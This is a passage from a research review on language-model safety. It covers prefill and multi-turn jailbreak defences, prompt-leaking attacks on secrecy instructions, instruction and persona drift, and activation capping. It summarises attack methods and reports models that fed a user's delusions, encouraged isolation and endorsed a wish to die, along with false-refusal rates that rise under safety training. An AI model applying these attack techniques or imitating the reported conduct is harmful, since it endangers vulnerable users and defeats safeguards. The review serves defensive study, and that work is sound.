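The unmodified model refused 14.0% of these harmless questions, so the lower figures for the added checks in the false-refusal column presumably count only what each check flagged. A user would still get the model's own refusals. On seven ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming, the probe's highest false-alarm rate was 1.8%. In the Gemma results, deep alignment slightly lowered the false-refusal rate on XSTest, although Zhang and colleagues say that it substantially increases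 false refusals.

The probe also worked against attacks other than prefills, cutting the average success of four adversarial prompt attacks on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. It still caught over 99% of 100-token prefills after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. This breadth makes sense because the probe checks the text the model has produced, however the attacker obtained it. But Zhang and colleagues describe no attack designed to fool the probe itself, and a defence can look much stronger before attackers adapt to it.

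Each check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds, while a separate classifier took nearly half a second to read a 10,000-token answer. But some harmful text can reach the user before a check stops the answer, and the probe needs access to activations, which many hosted services don't provide to outside developers. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can also switch the probe off.

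Any-Depth Alignment also provides some evidence about reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's open-weights reasoning model, gpt-oss, was among the models that refused less than 10% of the time after a prefill of only 25 tokens. Restarting the turn worked less well on a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, but the probe still caught nearly all the harmful text. These tests forced harmful text on the models, so they do not show whether a reasoning model that decides to refuse on its own would still refuse after thousands more tokens of reasoning.

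### Making the model decide first

If the first few tokens largely determine the rest of an answer, both attackers and developers can use them to steer it. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained models to begin every reply with a short assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, before the answer itself. The defence is for conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. By the last message, the model may be more likely to begin by agreeing.

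Ma and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning on an equal mix of scripted attacks of this kind and harmless conversations. The reward depended only on the final reply. In one version, a separate classifier judged whether the reply was safe. In the other, a simple rule checked whether the model's decision to answer or refuse matched the conversation's known type, attack or harmless, so no other model had to judge the reply. The rule also required the model to write something after its decision, so that it couldn't earn the reward by declaring a refusal and never answering.

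The table compares both versions with the original models. The safety figures are the percentages of replies that a GPT-5-mini judge rated safe. XSB, like XSTest, measures false refusals.

| Model | Training | Safe replies, average of five test sets | Safe replies to human-written attacks | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
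| Llama 3.1 8B | Rule-based reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Rule-based reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Classifier reward | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The training also worked, though less completely, against attacks it had not included. Three of the five test sets, including the human-written attacks, used methods absent from the training conversations. The trained models still gave harmful replies in 24.8% to 41.5% of the human-written conversations.

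Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which is hard to accept given the false-refusal rates. Llama's rate on XSTest roughly doubled, and with the rule-based reward both models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. Some of the gain in safety presumably comes from refusing more often. But other defences trained on the same data had similar problems. The best of them on Llama averaged 86.3% for safety and refused 50.3% of the XSB requests.

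The decision seems to control the reply. When the researchers forced a decision to refuse, even models without the extra training gave safe replies every time. When they forced a decision to comply, those models became much less safe. The trained models stayed considerably safer, so training had affected the reply as well as the decision. Removing the decision from the format did more damage than removing the assessment, and left the model less safe against human-written attacks than it was with no defence.

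Ma and colleagues also tested attacks that write part of the reply. They forced a refusal decision, then prefilled the start of a harmful answer after it. In the models without extra training, a few prefilled tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model stayed safe for longer, and its safety fell gradually as the prefill grew. On Qwen3, which can reason before it answers, the training added only a little protection.

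Shallow alignment had mostly moved to just after the model's decision. Ma and colleagues accept this because their defence assumes that attackers control only the user's messages. Under that assumption, their main tests replayed fixed scripts, so no attacker could change the next message after seeing that decision.

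## How instructions lose their hold in long conversations

A model can stop following an instruction even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose an operator's system prompt tells a model to reply in French. The model does so for several exchanges, then returns to English, although the instruction is still at the top of the text and nobody has withdrawn it. One explanation is that the model attends less to the instruction as the conversation grows. Another is that newer text competes with the instruction and leads the model to behave differently.

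### Measuring drift from the system prompt

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the other copy's latest message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program. If the system prompt required French, for example, the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. The team wrote 100 system prompts of this kind, covering languages, characters, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers.

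Across 200 eight-round conversations with another copy of itself, Llama 2 70B Chat gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention to the system prompt was decaying. They tracked one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B through 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. Simple dilution, as in the repeated-word attack, would reduce the share with every new token, whoever wrote it. The team proposes that the model's own text stays close to the system prompt in activation space, while a user's messages introduce new directions. They proved a version of this for a simplified transformer. The explanation fits their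 experiment awkwardly, because the "user" there was another copy of the same model.

Their remedy, split-softmax, increases attention to the system prompt while the model is running. If the system prompt's share is π, the method changes it to

$$\pi' = \pi^{k}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

and shrinks the other weights to fit. With k at 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%. The team compared this with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and with a method that runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. For a given loss on that test, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the other two did. It worked best in the early rounds, while repeating the system prompt worked best in the later ones.

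The results from the late rounds are weak evidence against attention decay as the full explanation for drift. Split-softmax boosts a small share of attention more than a large one, so if lost attention were the only cause, I would expect the method to help most late in the conversation. Li and colleagues claim only that drift and attention decay occur together. They also measured the two in different models, and they measured attention in only one head.

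### Lost attention or competing text

Attention weights alone can't settle the matter. Their total is fixed, so the instruction would lose attention under either explanation.

A better test would keep the conversation's length fixed and change its content. If length is the problem, meaningless filler should weaken an instruction as much as a real conversation does. If competition is the problem, even a short text that pushes the model toward different behavior should weaken it. A third test would keep the text unchanged, restore attention to the instruction to its first-round level, and check whether the model fully follows the instruction again. Split-softmax comes close to this, but extra attention could strengthen an instruction regardless of what weakened it.

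Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, measured this competition in short prompts. In their tests, the system prompt told the model to keep its contents secret, and the user's message tried to extract them. They ran 200,000 combinations on each of three open models. The secrecy instruction tended to get less attention relative to the attacking message when the attack succeeded than when it failed. This difference already appeared at the first token of the answer.

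The team then traced the two sets of tokens through the attention calculation. The tokens' activations were about equal in size, and their key vectors differed only slightly. The scores entering the softmax showed a clear gap, which was much larger in the resulting attention weights.

Yang and colleagues attribute the jump to the softmax, but their averages don't fully explain it. In Llama 2 7B Chat, about 1.5% of the attacking tokens had scores of zero or more, averaging 0.335, compared with 1.4% of the instruction's tokens, averaging 0.242. If all other tokens contributed almost nothing, as the team assumes, an attacking token would get only about 20% more weight on average. A few tokens with much higher scores probably account for the rest.

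These measurements show that an instruction can lose attention without a long conversation, but attackers wrote these messages to override the instruction, so ordinary conversation may not have the same effect. The comparison between successful and failed attacks also shows only a correlation, so the shift in attention could be an effect of the model's move toward compliance rather than its cause.

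### Drift in long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO*, a benchmark by Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), includes the filler test. They collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code or Codex CLI, two programs that let a model edit files and run commands over many steps. The main session had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 model steps.

To measure drift without disturbing the session, the researchers copied its text up to a chosen point, added an unrelated question and discarded the copy after the model answered. Their main results use five questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language is. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 means the answer fully fits the usual manner of an AI assistant. In one example, an answer that denied any preference scored 3, and one that chose Python scored 0.

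As a control, the team asked the same questions after meaningless filler that matched the real session's length and turn structure. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. The team tested 23 models from 10 organisations, and the table shows six of them.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
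| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning before answering predicted the size of the gap. Opus 4.1, which Ding and colleagues treat as a puzzling exception among Anthropic's models, scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had little room to fall. Llama 3.3 is a better example of a model that resisted.

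All 23 models read a transcript that a Claude model had written. For a GPT or Llama model, the test measures how much it adopts Claude's manner when Claude's words appear as its own. Nobody has yet measured how much each model would drift in a session it wrote itself. Codex sessions from the wider collection produced about half as much drift as Claude Code sessions in the same model, though the sessions also differed in other ways.

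The results are strong evidence that length is not the cause of this kind of drift, since filler of equal length had less effect on most models. Shuffled text from the same session, or text from an unrelated session, caused about as much drift as the original. The gap was present by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through a session, and shrank slightly afterwards. Models seem to pick up a manner of speaking from the kind of text they read. That fits the competition account, though competition may still work by drawing attention away from other text.

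When a session grows too long, the software replaces its older text with a summary, a step called compaction. This did not clearly reduce drift in Claude Sonnet 5. Across 169 compactions, the average drift gap changed by −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to +0.019. Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 of zero as not meaningful. That margin is generous, because the model's average gap was only 0.165. The data rule out a full reset on average, but compaction could still remove close to half of the drift.

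The measured size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. When five models scored Sonnet 5's answers, the average gap ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, so the judges disagreed even on its direction. They agreed better about which models drift more. The main judge's scores in tests of newer models from September 2026 gave a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

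Naming a favourite programming language also may not count as drift, because it doesn't break an instruction. A second test, which is closer to the problem of lost instructions, required models to reply with a single command, without introduction or formatting, and a program checked the result. The four Anthropic models in the main comparison broke this rule more often after real session text than after filler. Even when they obeyed it in both conditions, their answers were about 4.5 to 7 times as long after the session text. Newer models often pass strict format tests almost every time.

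### Restating the role

If newer text outweighs an old instruction, repeating the instruction later should help. Ding and colleagues added a short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a correctly formatted command. On Sonnet 5, this raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Stating the same rules twice, once before the session and once just before the question, raised it to 2.99.

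Exchanges with the same structure but on unrelated topics, such as unit conversion, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any brief, orderly interruption provides some of the benefit. On a separate set of format tests, 89.4% of answers were correct with the unrelated exchange, 90.2% with the reminder, and 82.1% with neither.

The near-perfect scores are less impressive because the model can read how to answer the test in the reminder. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will probably deny having a favourite language. However, the reminder still worked about 100 messages later. Restating the session's original goal had a weaker effect that faded.

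*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest comparison of when to intervene and what to say. In the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages. After every four messages, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The student was supposed to show the same level of symptoms throughout, so a falling score indicated drift.

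Some conversations received reminders on a fixed schedule, and others only when the score had moved far enough from its starting point. Each reminder was either two sentences telling the model to remember its role or the full description of the role. In another condition, a different model identified the symptoms that had faded and wrote a new instruction to restore them. The last column of the table covers the second rating onwards, when the reminders could begin to have an effect.

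| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the model only after it drifted had no reliable advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. It also typically took more reminders, with four or five per conversation when they were two sentences long or repeated the full role, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Repeating the full role worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed severe and moderate symptoms separately.

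The 87% figure for tailored instructions needs some care because much of the decline happened before any reminder. Over the whole conversation, the score still fell by 7.7 points, about 60% less than without reminders. The model writing the instructions was also given the ratings for each symptom, and the same scale then measured success. The intervention was therefore partly tailored to the test, as the assistant reminder was. Leins and colleagues present this result as exploratory, and it would be more convincing if judges using a different measure of the role found a similar benefit.

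In this study, the software removed each reminder from the conversation after one reply. Scores tended to hold steady across intervals with a reminder and fall across intervals without one. The assistant reminder in the coding study stayed in the conversation, which may be why its effect lasted longer.

### Whether drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. To measure drift, they gave a smaller model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation at each turn and calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. In one task, the model had to keep to a formal style and exactly three bullet points while later messages asked for something more casual. In another, it played a customer with a particular goal.

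The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range in the three open models they tested, and reminders of the goal usually lowered it. To estimate the level at which it settles, the team related each turn's divergence, D, to the change by the next turn:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. For Llama 3.1 8B, this balance point was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

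A negative b doesn't prove that anything is pulling the model back. Suppose the divergence is a constant c plus independent random noise at each turn. A lower value will then usually follow an unusually high one, because the noise doesn't carry over. The equation gives b = −1 and a settling level of c, even though the model never drifted or recovered. Two different models always make somewhat different predictions, so much of the measured divergence may have been there from the first turn.

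The conversations were also short, at about 8 to 10 turns. In the longer conversations that Leins and colleagues studied, drift slowed after the second rating but continued to the end. In the coding sessions, which were longer still, drift appeared early and didn't grow. The three studies measured different things, so these results can all be correct. None of them supports a general rule that instructions keep weakening throughout a conversation, or that the weakening always stops.

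### Losing track of a task over several turns

A model can also stay in its role and still lose track of what the user wants. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems and split the instructions for each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole task in one message.

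Splitting a task also rewords it, so the team gave the model all the pieces as a list in a single message. Performance stayed at 95.1% of the original level, which means rewording explains little of the loss. Rewording may matter more for systems that look up documents before answering. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), much of the loss for some of these systems came from rewording the question, before any conversation took place.

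Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and found that the models had mainly become less reliable. The models' scores in good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then kept relying on it after the user supplied more information. In a smaller test with two OpenAI models, the problem appeared even in two-turn conversations, which are too short for attention to the first message to have decayed much.

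A final message listing all the information again raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when the same list was the only message. Both messages contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score by about 14 points. This is some of the clearest evidence for competition from the earlier text, which included the model's own wrong answers.

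*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users never corrected a model's mistaken assumptions. It attributes most of the loss to models misunderstanding what users meant rather than to a lack of ability, and reports that rewriting the user's messages to make the intention clear recovered much of the performance. Real users do correct mistakes, but they also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found losses of up to roughly 30% when users changed what they wanted mid-conversation.

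Changes of mind allow a more direct test of competition. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks in which simulated users proposed a change to the task and then accepted or rejected it. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Version of the task | In one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.7 | 55.4 |
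| With clarifications that changed nothing | – | 51.0 |
| With a change proposed and accepted | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| With a change proposed and rejected | 84.2 | 47.4 |

A rejected change leaves the task unchanged, but mentioning one lowered scores by about 8 points over several turns, and by almost as much in a single message, where the original instruction was only a few lines away. Many of the new errors contained the rejected content, as we would expect if that content competes with the original instruction.

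The larger drop, from 91.7% to 55.4%, is harder to interpret. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on database tasks split over several turns, but above 92% when the tasks were given in one message. Such similar scores suggest that something in the split tasks or the marking limited all five. Long conversations don't always cause a large loss. On programming tasks, some current models fell only slightly, such as GPT-5.6 Luna (from 96% to 93%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (from 98% to 95%).

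Chen and colleagues also trained models to separate current requirements from abandoned ones. They gave one copy of a model only the final version of the task, in a single message. They gave a second copy the full conversation and trained it to bring its predictions closer to those of the first. This raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across four open models. The test tasks were new, but they came from the same four subjects as the training tasks and used the same patterns of clarification, acceptance and rejection. It remains unknown whether the trained models would also be better at continuing to follow a system prompt or at ignoring other kinds of distracting text.

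## How a model leaves its assistant character

Even without a system prompt, a chatbot has the character of a helpful AI assistant, which it learned in training. In some conversations it leaves that character. It may invent a human past, declare a special bond with the user, or begin to talk like a mystic. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of drift in models' activations and found one direction along which models move as they leave the assistant character.

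### Finding the direction

The researchers listed 275 characters, from consultants and tutors to pirates, ghosts and hive minds. They had three aligned models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play every character under five different system prompts and answer 240 questions each time. Different characters would answer these questions differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character or not at all.

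For each character with enough usable answers, the team averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of those answers to get one vector. They made a vector for the default assistant in the same way, using the same questions with either no system prompt or one instructing the model to answer as itself.

The team then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction with the next most variation, and so on. In all three models, the first direction ran from theatrical or fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. Each character's position on it was similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was 3% of the way in from the professional end of this direction, but much nearer the middle on each of the next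 nine.

The Assistant Axis itself is a simple subtraction:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{characters}}$$

The first term is the default assistant's vector, and the second is the average vector of the fully played characters. The resulting axis closely resembles the first principal direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. This resemblance is more informative than the existence of the axis, because subtracting one average from another always gives some direction.

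The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axis from aligned models and added it to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When completing a sentence about their job, the base models then described therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. Post-training presumably built the assistant from helpful human characters that the model had already learned in pretraining.

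### What a position on the axis predicts

A model's position on the axis is the projection of its activation onto the axis, which is the dot product of the activation with the axis scaled to length one. A high value means the model is close to its assistant character.

Pushing a model towards low values made it more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a moderate push, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under a very strong push, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

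The team also tested whether position predicts harm. They had a model play a character for one turn while answering an innocent question, then asked it a harmful one, using 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Position therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm, and much of the rest depends on which character the model has adopted. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers.

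### Conversations that move a model

Lu and colleagues next studied conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI, with 100 on each subject. All three models tested stayed near the assistant end while coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in the emotional and philosophical conversations. This drift occurred with each of the three models used to play the user.

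The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. However, successive messages in a conversation tend to resemble each other, so the latest one also carries information about those before it.

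Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models in their assistant character. Models drifted when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, asked what their experience was like, requested writing in a particular voice, or confided something painful. Ding and colleagues found drift in coding too, but their sessions were much longer, and they scored answers rather than measuring activations.

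*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding about emotion. The study broke down the activations of Gemma 3 4B into thousands of directions that tend to stand for recognisable concepts or behaviours. One of them was active in nearly all stories and most role-play, but in only 4.3% of ordinary assistant conversations. That figure rose to 23% when users expressed stress and to 16.2% when they expressed anger, and in these emotional conversations the assistant sometimes began to write theatrically, with stage directions. Gemma switched into this state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

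Danilov and colleagues also found that a model playing a character keeps much of the assistant's character. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples, whether Gemma answered as itself or as a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog. Characters in stories the model narrated mostly lacked such features. Taking on a role may therefore add to the assistant's character rather than replace it. A single number for distance cannot show this.

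### Three routes to failure

In their case studies, Lu and colleagues saw models leave the assistant character in three ways, one of which was in response to a single jailbreak prompt. One such prompt told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped as it began to answer unethical requests. Ordinary requests for explanations later brought the projection back up. Qwen had complied with every earlier harmful request, but when the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

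A user can also escalate slowly. In a conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept insisting that there was more to it. Qwen's projection fell over many turns. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was calling the user a pioneer.

The third route can occur without anyone trying to break the model's safety training. In two conversations, a simulated user in distress confided in the model and grew attached to it. Qwen promised constant companionship and encouraged the user to withdraw from other people. Llama endorsed what it should have recognised as a wish to die. Both models' projections had declined gradually.

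### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' repair, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection. At each chosen layer, for every token, the software replaces the activation h as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

The vector v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the threshold. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the software adds enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

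For example, if activations had two numbers instead of thousands, the axis might be (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold 4. The activation (3, −1) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, which is 3 below the threshold. The cap adds three times the axis, which gives (4.8, 1.4), whose projection is 4. The part of the activation at right angles to the axis stays the same. The activation (5, 4) has a projection of 6.2, so the cap doesn't change it.

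The team chose the threshold by trying several percentiles of the projections from all the answers they had generated, in and out of character. The 25th worked best. They report that it is also close to the assistant's average, which seems inconsistent with the assistant's place at one end of the range. If the threshold is at that average, the cap also alters about half of ordinary replies, though most only slightly. Capping a single layer had little effect, so the final version covers 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of the network.

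Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Without capping, such jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work with it. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence barely changed, and a few improved.

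These results probably make capping look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test. The four benchmarks also don't test the abilities that capping seems most likely to damage. Requests for a distinctive literary voice move a model away from its assistant character, so a capped model might write duller fiction or play characters less well.

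Separate evidence supports correcting only the activations that need it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave two models system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back. Methods that changed only tokens below a threshold preserved general ability better and produced much less repetition in long conversations than adding the same vector to every token.

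### How far the cap generalises

All three routes lowered the projection, and capping improved the model's behaviour in every case study. With the cap, Qwen still accepted the role of information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. It also stopped encouraging the user's theories about AI consciousness, and both models gently directed the distressed users towards other people. A filter for suspicious prompts could not have covered every case, because the distressed users wrote nothing that a filter should block.

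The evidence for generalisation across triggers is uneven, however. Only the single-prompt route has a measured success rate. The evidence for the others is a handful of conversations, which the team also used to check its choice of settings. The team replayed the original user messages word for word, so the simulated users could not react to the capped model's answers. A few hundred fresh conversations of each kind, with and without the cap, would be much better evidence.

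Nobody seems to have published a test of capping against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could look for requests that produce harm while the model remains in its assistant character. Technical how-to questions keep the projection high, so the cap would change little if a harmful request took that form. Activation-level defences can fail badly against informed attackers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an informed attack that succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against a detector with a previously reported attack success rate of 0%. A suitable test of capping might follow *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), in which researchers trained a new attacker from scratch against each defended model.

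The cap may also need adjusting for each language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis was 0.911 in Spanish but only 0.378 in Swahili. Noise can't explain the low Swahili figure, since two separate extractions in Swahili agreed at 0.886. A cap with a threshold calibrated on English would alter the model's default state in all 30 other languages, especially those with little text on the web.

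The mismatch may matter less in practice than it sounds. When Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen towards the assistant during jailbreaks in nine languages, each language's own axis reduced harmful answers slightly more than the English axis did. The difference was statistically significant at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. The direction of the English axis therefore seems to carry over fairly well to other languages, even if the English threshold does not.

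### Attractor states in conversations between models

A human user can bring a drifting model back to its assistant character by asking for a checklist, but two models talking to each other might never make such a request. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied where conversations between models end up. An attractor state here is a conversational style that a model settles into regardless of the topic.

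The main comparison used seven models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok, Qwen and Nemotron families. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. Some debates paired a model with a copy of itself, and others paired different models. Ko and Geiping converted every reply into a vector that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the result reflected the way the models talked more than the topic.

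When models debated copies of themselves, the debates started in a shared region, and then each model's debates moved towards a separate region. Discussions without assigned sides followed the same pattern, and a few debates that the researchers ran three times ended in similar places each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted into commenting on the conversation itself. Grok 4.1 disagreed most, while Nemotron became emphatic and agreeable.

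Ko and Geiping also offer a score for how separate these regions are, but it shows less than they claim. They divide the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and treat any value above one as separation. Written out, the score is

$$S(A)=1+\frac{W(B)+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

where W is the spread of a model's endpoints, μ is their centre and B is the neighbour. This is above one for any two models with some spread, and it equals two when their regions are identical. Four of the eight reported scores are below two. The regions may still be distinct, but the repeated runs are better evidence for that than the score.

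When different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Some models moved further than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have ended with its own copy and 1 means it ends at its partner's usual endpoint, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. Opinions did not follow this pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften their positions, while Grok kept its positions.

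### Comparing attractors with the axis

The axis describes activations inside a model and has a similar meaning in all three models tested, while attractors describe the text that models write and differ from model to model. The accounts could both be right, with the axis showing how far a model has moved from the assistant and the attractor showing where it is going. Lu and colleagues' finding about the latest message may connect the two. If a model's position depends mainly on what it has just read, the messages between two copies that have started to drift will tend to keep both of them there.

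Nobody seems to have tested this by measuring the axis during such conversations, and one result complicates it. Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely with each other, usually ended in gratitude and abstract spiritual language, which it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in four of the seven models they tested, including models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The language sounds much like the mystical prose that Lu and colleagues produced by pushing models far from the assistant. Yet after these dialogues, models gave safe answers to harmful requests more often than before.

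The improvement may have little to do with the spiritual content. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, a dialogue about arithmetic also made harmful answers less likely. The dialogues that reached the attractor and those that did not came mostly from different models, which confounds the comparison. Even so, the result suggests that leaving the assistant character does not always make a model more harmful, as do the angels in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

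### Whether there is a fixed character to leave

All of this assumes that the assistant is a well-defined character. Ko and Geiping summarise an objection by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who argued in 2025 that post-training never defines it coherently. On this view, the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills the gaps from its training data. Drift would then have no fixed starting point, and a model that behaves strangely with a distressed user might be inventing an unwritten part of its character rather than leaving it.

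Lopez-Sola and colleagues describe a rival account, in which pretraining teaches a model many characters and post-training selects and refines one. The principal component analysis gives this account some support, since the default assistant was consistently near the edge of the range in three models from different companies. But that position is an average over answers to general questions. Most of those questions would not test what the character does under pressure, so it can have a clear average manner and still be undefined in the situations where drift occurs.

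The differences between languages fit the objection better, because they occur within a single model. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have learned somewhat different assistants from different bodies of text, though they cannot check this without the training data. Weaker role-playing could also contribute, since 37.9% of answers in the least-resourced languages were fully in character, compared with 82.4% in the best-resourced.

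The objection casts more doubt on capping as a remedy than on the measurements. A cap that holds a model near its average professional manner still cannot supply a good response that training never specified. Lu and colleagues partly accept this. They argue that developers need to construct the character carefully as well as stabilise it, and they don't claim that the capped replies to suicidal users were the best possible. If gaps in the character cause the drift, then training a model on how its assistant should handle grief, delusion or questions about its own nature should reduce movement along the axis in those conversations, even without a cap.

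## Requests that safety training did not cover

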